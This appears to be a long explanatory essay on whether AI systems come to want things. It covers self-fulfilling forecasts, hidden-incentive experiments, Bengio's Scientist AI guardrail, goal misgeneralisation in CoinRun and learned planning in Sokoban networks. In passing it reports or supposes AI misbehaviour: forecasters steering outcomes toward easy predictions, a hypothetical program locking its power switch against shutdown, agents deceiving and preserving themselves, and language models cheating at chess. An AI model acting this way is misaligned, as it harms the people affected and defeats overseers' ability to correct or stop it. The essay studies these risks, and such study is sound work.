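A forecaster scores best by overstating the chance by 7.5 percentage points, which gives up some accuracy but pushes the coin towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response to forecasts varies smoothly and has no special structure, the report with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

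In the paper's own bank example, forecasting a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 chance of a run makes that the true chance. The logarithmic loss is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster restricted to honest answers would do equally well whether it made a run unlikely or likely. Without that restriction, the best forecast under the paper's formula for the depositors' response is about 0.97, which leads to a true chance of about 0.94. The forecaster makes a run likely and also exaggerates its chance. In the simplified example it has no reason to exaggerate, because the depositors react in only two ways.

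Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a model and gradually adjusting it on the latest data both lead to forecasts that confirm themselves or nearly do. These methods encourage honest forecasts, but they don't select for the least harmful one. They can even predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges on the model with the highest loss, once the model's effects are included. It also mentions a student who hears that she will probably do badly in an exam, stops studying and does badly. A model that made that forecast would look accurate and never learn that encouragement could have changed the result.

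Training on a fixed record doesn't reward a forecaster for influencing outcomes, and ordinary retraining can produce harmful self-confirming forecasts without giving the forecaster an incentive to seek them. That incentive appears when someone scores forecasters on outcomes that include their own effects and then keeps the most accurate. A newspaper could create it by accident if it compared the ten-year records of several forecasting programs and bought the one with the best record. *Joint Scoring Rules* names economic competition as one source of this incentive, along with training methods that breed new models from the most successful ones.

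### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning programs would change their own data to make their task easier. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, even with unlimited capacity and training. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

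In the first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction was zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying on the next step. A program could therefore reduce its later error by making a worse prediction now. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the program slightly after each prediction to reduce that prediction's error, almost never taught it to do this.

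The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusts only to its present error, but the replacement step compares learners after their earlier predictions have had their effects. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the deliberately wrong prediction. The researchers measured success by accuracy throughout.

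The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in any given round, whatever the agent had done before. But an agent that always defected lost half a point every round, while one that always cooperated broke even. The researchers set the agent to consider only the current reward, so it should have defected. Ordinary training again produced the intended behavior, but population-based training often did not.

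A common method called Q-learning sometimes failed this test without any population. It estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, when it broke even, and defected after defecting, when it lost half a point. Its estimate for cooperation could therefore be as high as its estimate for defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards is evidently not enough to stop it from learning behavior that increases later rewards.

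Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. Population-based training made the system more accurate at predicting clicks, but also made it change readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated. The extra change in interests appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that a learner has to predict fairly well before it can exploit such an incentive. The researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so it does not show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

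They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This reduced most of the failures in the two simple tests to near the level of ordinary training, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition between forecasters instead. If two programs forecast the same bank and each earns its score minus the other's, making the run more certain improves both scores and gives neither program an advantage.

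*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's predictions. In the experiment, 201 participants made the same kind of choice in five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI used the same prediction policy throughout, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the participants changed their behavior. The AI needed no incentive to cause this change. An observer who saw only the results might think the AI had improved, and a company choosing between forecasters could reward one for changing people's behavior in this way.

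Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal that a forecaster is changing the events it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find forecasters that shape events and still make predictions that no feasible test can distinguish from the true outcomes. To find out whether a forecast caused a bank run, an investigator would need to know what depositors would have done without the forecast.

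### Brains that act to make predictions true

In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, prediction and action are parts of one process. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep its surprise low. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln P(*o*), the same as the logarithmic loss. A brain usually cannot calculate this surprise, so Friston proposes that it instead minimises "free energy", which is never smaller than the surprise.

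The brain can reduce the mismatch between a prediction and its sensory input either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. To raise an arm, it predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the sensations match. Friston treats larger aims in the same way. In his account, an animal that seeks food has a prior belief (one held before looking at the evidence) that it will be well fed.

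The main objection is the dark-room problem. If brains only tried to avoid surprise, an animal could find a dark, silent room and stay there, where it could predict everything that happened, but animals don't do this. Friston and his defenders reply that surprise depends on what an animal expects, and that animals have evolved to expect food, warmth and company, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising to them.

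Here is an example of the reply with invented numbers. Suppose an animal will certainly go hungry if it stays in the room and has a 0.8 chance of eating if it leaves. One animal has a prior belief of 0.9 that it will be fed, and another has a prior belief of 0.1.

| Prior probability of being fed | Expected surprise if it stays | Expected surprise if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.545 |
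| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.863 |

The first animal leaves and the second stays, although they agree about where the food is. Fuller versions of the theory also give the animal a reason to explore, by adding credit for what it would learn. But the prior belief about being fed acts as an objective, because minimising expected surprise here gives the same choice as maximising expected utility if each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its prior probability.

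Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers the dark room a serious problem because it shows how hard it is for purely predictive models to explain motivation. He argues that solutions within such models either fail to fit the evidence or require computations that no brain could carry out. He allows that Friston's more abstract principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. He also thinks real systems could contain many forms of motivational state consistent with such principles.

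The numerical example supports the objection that the reply reintroduces desire under another name. The animal's belief that it is well fed doesn't give way to evidence of hunger, as an ordinary belief would, but persists and makes the animal act until the evidence matches it. Smith distinguished desires from beliefs in the same way. Defenders of the theory can accept this and say that they have explained what desires are. Their theory would then be a version of the Humean theory in unusual vocabulary, not an example of knowledge producing action by itself.

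The difference between the two kinds of predictor matters more to engineers than the label. The newspaper's program, trained on a fixed record, adjusts its forecasts to fit the world. An active-inference system can also act on the world to make its forecasts come true, so the fact that it only minimises prediction error does not make it harmless.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed building a machine of the first kind and keeping it that way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this "Scientist AI" as a system that would explain and forecast without pursuing goals. It could help human researchers and act as a guardrail by estimating the danger of actions that other AI agents propose. The proposal responds to evidence that existing agents sometimes deceive people or act to preserve themselves.

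The most developed account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), sets out a formal argument that the part that makes the predictions is safe. Several of the researchers work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea. Their design has safeguards at three points.

The first concerns the data. A system that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it, including the wish to survive. Scientist AI would instead receive most texts as records that somebody made a claim. Given a banker's statement that "the bank is sound", it would learn that the banker said so on a certain date and would estimate separately whether it was true. Someone could then ask about the bank and get that estimate instead of a forecast of what a banker would say.

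The second safeguard is "consequence-invariant" training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody may reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its forecasts. This rule excludes the selection that caused trouble in Krueger's experiments. Developers may record those outcomes and train a future system on them, but only as further evidence about the world.

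The third is a layer of ordinary code, called the scaffold, that selects what to release. For the bank, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate what would happen if the newspaper published each possible number. Publishing either 0.2 or 0.98 would make that number accurate, so the scaffold would choose between them by a rule that people had written and could inspect, such as picking the less harmful one. The scaffold would also use the predictor as a guardrail, withholding any forecast whose release would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk from releasing nothing.

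Bengio and colleagues measure this increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the chance of a run is 0.2 when no forecast is published, its log-odds are −1.39. Publishing a forecast of 0.98 would raise them to 3.89, an increase of 5.28, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it. Publishing a forecast of 0.2 would change nothing, so it would pass. A forecast that raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.3 would add only 0.54 and also pass, so whether the guardrail blocks a harmful forecast depends on the threshold people choose.

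This design still ranks outcomes, but it does so in the scaffold, which people can read, rather than in a network they would have to decipher. The predictor supplies the world model, and the rule against harm supplies at least part of an objective. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

Their safety theorem deals with the possibility that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with a similar training loss and gives an upper limit:

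P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, or very large ones. They also argue that *C* is modest because training never rewards such a plot.

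These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues do not derive real ones from a working system. They state what sorting texts into claims and facts must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. They also assume that the trained predictor approaches the best estimate the data allow. Even then, the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, or interactions between predictors. They also have not fully solved how to tell whether a system's stated reasoning reflects everything it has learned. As of July 2026, Scientist AI was therefore a detailed research programme with a conditional safety argument, and there was not yet a machine to test against it.

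The rule on selection may also be hard to maintain outside a laboratory, because it restricts an organisation's decisions as much as an algorithm. An engineer can keep results from the field out of the training code. It is much harder to stop a company from noticing which of its forecasters customers consider most accurate and building more like it, a choice that Bengio and colleagues forbid.

Heitzig's friendly criticism in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) is that choosing between self-confirming forecasts is itself an act, and that a capable system could bias the choice towards outcomes it happened to like. He also rejects an earlier safeguard of asking the machine what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who reads the answer knows that this condition is false, and the answer therefore describes a situation they are not in.

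Heitzig proposes that the machine report a set of probabilities chosen by a mathematical rule. The set must be the smallest one that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole set, acted on any part of it, or got no answer. In the bank example, the chance is 0.2 if the machine says nothing and also 0.2 if it announces 0.2, so it reports only 0.2. A wider version of the rule would also include 0.98, because announcing 0.98 would lead to a chance of 0.98.

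This removes the machine's discretion but does not make the answer safe. If depositors would take silence as a bad sign and panic, the smallest set would contain only 0.98, and the machine would announce the run. Bengio's scaffold could choose 0.2 instead, because it may consider harm. A town that depended on the bank seems to have little reason to prefer Heitzig's rule, which avoids favouring any outcome, over a scaffold that openly favours the harmless one.

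### Turning tools into agents

Another objection is that people will turn good predictors into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. An agent can act at once, without waiting as a tool must for a person to approve and carry out each step. It can also learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which data to collect or which calculation to run next. Gwern concludes that all problems, even those that look like pure prediction, are problems of choosing actions.

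The word "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure comes from people who want better results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because their customers ask for them. It adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, so a company might get some of this behavior without deciding to add it.

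*Tools want to become agents* describes another route. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than any person, so the best plan might be to run the tool as an agent. The tool could recommend this without wanting independence, simply because the recommendation answers the question. The owner would still have to carry out the plan, but someone who asked for the best plan is likely to be tempted to.

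Gwern's claim about efficiency is plausible for tasks that require many quick decisions, but less convincing for intelligence in general. A system could get most of its knowledge from predicting fixed data and need only a small additional part to choose actions. A pure predictor would then understand almost as much as an agent, but it would also be easy to turn into one. A short program could use it to predict the result of each action, then carry out the action with the best predicted result. The newspaper's owner could do this by connecting the forecaster to a trading account that makes money when the bank's shares fall. Publishing 0.98 would then serve the program's goal, even though the forecaster would have no more knowledge than before.

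## Game-playing networks that learn goals from training

The newspaper's owner could turn a forecaster into an agent by writing a short program to choose among its forecasts. Researchers train networks to play video games without writing such a program. They supply the screen image, a set of moves and a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it plays well. Some of these networks learn to head for the same place in every level, or to form and revise plans, although nobody programmed a destination or a planner.

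### How a reward changes a choice

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train such a network. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the program picks an action at random using those probabilities. When a reward *R* arrives, the program adjusts every number θ in the network:

θ ← θ + α × *R* × ∂ ln π(*a*) / ∂θ

Here π(*a*) is the probability of the chosen action, and α, the step size, limits how much one experience can change θ. The last factor is the slope of ln π(*a*), which gives the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves θ in that direction, a negative reward moves it in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero leaves it unchanged.

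Suppose a controller for the sluice contains a single number θ and can either open the sluice or leave it shut. Its probability of opening the sluice is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), so it opens it half the time when θ is 0. The slope of ln *p* with respect to θ is 1 − *p*. The engineer sets the step size to 1 and gives a reward of 1 whenever the controller opens the sluice and the reservoir fills.

| Stage | θ | Probability of opening | Change after the next rewarded opening |
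|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 | 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.50 |
| After one rewarded opening | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.38 |
| After two | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.71) = 0.29 |

Averaged over many trials, this rule moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, so the training program, not the controller, is optimising. The controller holds one number, θ, and the reward appears only in the formula that changes it. The engineer could delete the reward after the second opening, and the controller would still open the sluice 71 percent of the time.

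The controller has no world model either. With more training, it would open the sluice almost every time and probably flood the village, without predicting a flood or even a full reservoir. A machine can therefore learn to do harm without reaching any harmful conclusion.

Networks that play games have far more numbers, and their action probabilities depend on what is on the screen. Rewards also tend to come late. The simplest form of the method credits every action in a game with the reward that followed. If a game gives a reward only after fifty moves, training makes all fifty more likely, including any that contributed nothing.

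### Search that nobody wrote

In the 2019 argument about the coffee robot, Russell said that instrumental goals were a problem for any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which he thought described nearly all AI at the time. LeCun replied that people train these systems in advance and the systems then "execute the task with no regards to the objective". He inferred that they cannot depart from their original behavior by themselves. He acknowledged that researchers had plenty of machines that found new strategies in games and simple simulations, but he knew of no good design for one that could do so in the real world.

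The sluice controller fits LeCun's description. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues likewise held in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that a finished system's output no longer depends on the objective its trainers used. But LeCun's inference doesn't follow from this. If Samuel had frozen the weights in his checkers program, it would still have searched for a good move in positions it had never encountered. Samuel wrote that search by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training alone could produce one.

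Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that runs its own search, they call the network a "mesa-optimiser" and the standard it searches by its "mesa-objective". The programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training.

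Training could instead produce a large set of good habits, and Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to show when it would favour search. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Training has a budget of *P* bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviors still under consideration. A network that can do *x* bits of searching in any situation costs *f*(*x*) to build. The rest of the budget goes into habits, which training has to divide among all the situations. Each situation then gets this much optimisation:

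(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, if the budget is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses 50 of them, the whole budget allows 20 bits of search.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each if training builds only habits | Bits for each if training builds only search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, habits work better than search when there are few kinds of situation, but worse when there are more than 50. They admit that the model rests on many questionable assumptions, but its result is consistent with experience of games. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, while the best programs they knew of for chess and Go searched explicitly.

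Memory also helps a network to search, by storing intermediate results. Pressure to keep a network simple may favour search too, since a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on computing time favours habits. Training may fail to find a search procedure because it improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a learned optimiser and were sure that existing systems did not produce dangerous ones.

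### Reward and what comes with it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that if a network did learn to search for ways to reach a goal, there is little reason to expect that goal to be reward. He imagined someone who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button has this effect, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a choice it made in order to get the button pressed. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to stop putting trash away.

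Byrnes had left open whether a robot trained with a remote control would come to like its owner's approval or the button. Turner gives a reason to think it is less likely to like the button, though he accepts that some people seek reward for its own sake and that a machine could too.

Turner later added that the essay addressed policy-gradient methods that use no explicit model of the environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A possible example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the ones that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug were on the other side of the world, this method would eventually send the agent to get it. Turner replied that the proof of this assumes conditions that fail in the real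 world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. His reply is good for learners like the sluice controller, but weaker for a machine designed to search for the highest predicted reward, like Russell's coffee robot. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before this kind of training begins.

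His essay also argues that if reward always comes with something else, training that selects for reward selects equally for the other thing. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a network that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red objects, and nobody could tell which until a maze had a blue door. Drexler's argument that developers select for usefulness does not rule out a network that seeks red objects, because it would be as useful during training as one that seeks doors.

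### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game that suits this test. A character starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only reaching the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the networks still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

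A network that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same experiment to explain the term, and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. A further test suggests that "move right" describes its behavior better. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the character could pass the place where the coin used to be, it kept moving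 right, through the wall, in all 114 cases.

The same test distinguished the network's "actor", which chose actions, from its "critic", which estimated the reward still to come. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses the critic's estimates to help determine which of the actor's choices to strengthen. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them, but the actor still moved the character past the wall. The network's estimate of reward was therefore wrong about the coin and did not control the character's movements.

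This counts against the idea that the network had learned the coin's value and rejected it. Nothing in training had required the network to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2 percent of the training levels, the networks became much better at going for the coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

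In a different game, an agent learned an instrumental goal and kept pursuing it when it was no longer useful. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then supplied twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

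It's still unclear whether these networks pursue goals by searching for ways to reach them. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test for whether a path looks more like the behaviour of a system with a destination or one with a fixed set of reactions. The test classified paths to the wrong destination as goal-directed. But they had generated those paths by rule in a simple grid, to imitate the behaviour they had seen, so the result supports their definition without showing how the CoinRun network works internally. They also said that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimisation. The network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. It could have learned to press right and jump when something was in the way, which would be enough to produce everything they observed.

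### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is harder to play by habit. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto target squares, but can't pull them, so a box in a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid.

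Their network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its moves would do. It learned from reward over 250 million moves. Its three layers of memory are still a good place to keep a plan, because they are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The network also runs three rounds of computation before every move.

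Bush and colleagues first looked for plans with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular fact in a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off a given square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The smallest probes received only the network's 32 numbers for one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle themselves. They predicted far better than probes that received the board directly. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

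As the network computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. On the squares of the short route, they added numbers that the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long route, numbers for the correct direction. They counted a change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They changed the agent's own route in 200 levels and a box's route in 200. As a control, they added numbers from untrained probes.

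| Layer altered | Agent's route changed | Same, with untrained probes | Box's route changed | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between untrained probes, but the difference is large, especially in the third layer. In the successful cases the agent still put every box on a target, so the researchers had changed how it acted without changing what it achieved. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which a plan improved.

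Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network holds routes in grids of numbers, and each of these grids stands for a direction. A high number on a square in a "down" grid means the agent will push a box on that square downwards. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time from both ends. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Clearing the 59 grids that held routes reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other grids.

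Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, which would make it the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues could describe only in theory in 2019. The network clearly builds and compares routes, but it is more debatable whether it also represents an objective explicitly. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones, and together these numbers act somewhat like a score.

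This score differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The network's numbers for a route don't reflect the route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An observer who only watched the agent play might wrongly conclude that it weighs the penalty for each step.

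### Plans and world models in other networks

Sokoban's simple grid closely matches the layout of these networks. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a network with a more ordinary design, but they left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) extends the evidence to an open-ended world where agents forage. Networks with memory but no explicit world model developed behavior and internal activity that resemble planning. This makes it less likely that the Sokoban result is specific to one puzzle, although a resemblance to planning is weaker evidence than a plan that researchers can alter.

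Networks trained only to predict can learn similar things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers, and when they edited that position, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Othello-GPT therefore acquired a world model and used it, but its training did not favor winning moves over other legal ones. It is close to the machine Hawkins had in mind, which understands a game without trying to win it.

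*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, represents how a line of text should end and uses this to choose the words leading up to the ending. The evidence covers planning only within a single line, but it counts against the assumption that a system that produces one word at a time can't plan beyond the next word.

Modern language models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple version of this, in which agents learn to pursue one object and then, in some cases, a second. It examines whether an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue in a new situation. A developer would need reliable predictions of this kind to know in advance whether a system will go for the coin or run past it.

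### When training produces pursuit

Training is more likely to make a network pursue a goal when situations vary too much for stored reactions to work, when early mistakes have lasting effects, and when the network has enough memory and computing time to compare alternatives. Sokoban meets all three conditions. The sluice controller, with one number and two actions, could only acquire a habit. CoinRun is harder to classify because its levels vary widely, but running right and avoiding obstacles works in all of them.

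Habitual and goal-directed behavior can look the same until something interferes. If a sluice gate jams, a controller that has learned only to open it will keep sending the same command. A network that plans might open a second gate farther along the valley, if its world model includes that gate. It could do this without representing reward and, as far as anyone knows, without feeling anything. Whether pursuing a goal in this way counts as wanting is a separate question.

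LeCun's claim is therefore true of the objective that trainers use, but a trained system may still have a goal of its own. Training built a route-finding procedure into the Sokoban networks, so they can handle a new puzzle after the reward is gone.

A harmful conclusion would also affect the two sluice systems differently. If the habitual controller learned that opening the sluice floods the village, it would not use that knowledge to cause the flood or to prevent it. The planning network could use the knowledge that a guard at the second gate will close it, just as the Sokoban network uses the knowledge that a wall blocks a route. It would look for a way around the guard unless training had also taught it to leave guards alone. If no guard ever stood at a gate during training, its behavior in training would not show what it would do when it encountered one.

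## The chess engine and the meaning of wanting

A machine that tries a second gate when the first one jams behaves like someone who wants a full reservoir. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a machine really wants anything, and a chess program is a convenient test of their arguments. The chess program Stockfish beats any human player, but few people think it enjoys chess.

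Stockfish looks ahead and chooses moves by minimax, as Samuel's checkers program did, but it uses a neural network to score the positions where the search stops. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that such a program would play worse without the network and much worse if it could not look ahead.

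Suppose Stockfish is attacking the enemy king and the opponent closes the line its rooks need. Stockfish searches again from the new position and may start pushing a pawn on the other side of the board. If the opponent stops the pawn, it may exchange pieces and head for an ending in which its extra knight wins. Even if someone erased its memory of earlier searches after every move, it would still head for a win, because it would apply the same scores and choice rule to each new position.

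### What lies outside the board

More computing power and staying switched on would both help Stockfish win. Yet it uses only the processor threads and memory that its user allows, and does nothing to stop anyone from closing it. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, it doesn't interfere with people, because its world model includes only chess positions and legal moves, not its power switch, and its only actions are those moves.

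Suppose a chess program scores its plans by their chance of winning. A slow plan wins 95 percent of finished games, and a quick plan wins 85 percent. The operator gets bored and closes the program in 30 percent of slow games but never in quick ones, and an unfinished game doesn't count as a win.

| What the program can model and do | Slow plan | Quick plan | Lock the power switch, then slow plan | Choice |
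|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board only | 0.95 | 0.85 | Not available | Slow plan |
| The board and the operator | 0.665 | 0.85 | Not available | Quick plan |
| The board, the operator and a lock | 0.665 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Lock the switch |

The objective is the same in every row. Once the program can model the operator, it gives up some winning chances to keep him from closing it, using only chess moves. Once it also has a lock, it uses the lock instead. The fact that Stockfish does nothing about the power switch is therefore poor evidence about a machine that can model its own power supply. A wider set of actions can matter even in chess. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reported that some language models cheated when researchers set them to play against Stockfish.

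### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do, and used chess computers as an example. From the "physical stance", one applies the laws of physics to its parts. For Stockfish, that would mean following the currents in a processor, which nobody could do for a whole game. From the "design stance", one assumes that it works as its makers intended, so a programmer can read the code and predict how the search will proceed. From the "intentional stance", one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A beginner who knows nothing about the code can predict that Stockfish will take an undefended queen.

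Garry Kasparov, then world champion, used this kind of reasoning in 1996 against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He lost the first game after the computer offered a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". In an article that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he explained that in the remaining games he tried to give the machine no concrete goal to calculate towards. If it could not win material or attack the king, it drifted and got into trouble. He wrote that he could work out its priorities and adjust his play, but it could not do the same to him. He won the match but lost the rematch a year later. His method depended on what Deep Blue was trying to achieve, and would have worked equally well whether or not the computer cared about the result.

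The intentional stance can also mislead. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which the program has a material advantage but can never win. In one of them, Stockfish recommended a line of play, and its assessment changed to a draw only as it went through the moves one by one. Someone who assumed that Stockfish wants to win and always knows how would have made the wrong prediction. The design stance explains Stockfish's mistake, since a search that stops too early relies on a score that favours the side with more pieces.

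Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior, and that there is nothing more to having them. This standard may seem too easy to meet, since we could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall and believes it is already there. Dennett answered that we learn nothing new about the lectern by describing it this way. Saying that Stockfish wants to win is much more useful, because we can then predict the likely result of a game from positions nobody has seen before.

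Others think that what happens inside a system also matters. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every response in a vast table. A chess table like this could play exactly like Stockfish without comparing any moves. But if someone changed a rule, such as letting pawns move sideways, the table would be useless, while a program that searches could use the new rule as soon as a programmer added it, though its scores might need adjusting. So a claim about the inside of a machine leads to a prediction about its behavior in a new situation.

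### Soares's argument from long tasks

By 2023, language models could write and answer questions but did not seem to want much. Some people thought this counted against the expectation that AI systems would become goal-driven agents. Soares replied that November in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, arguing that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, were more or less the same fact.

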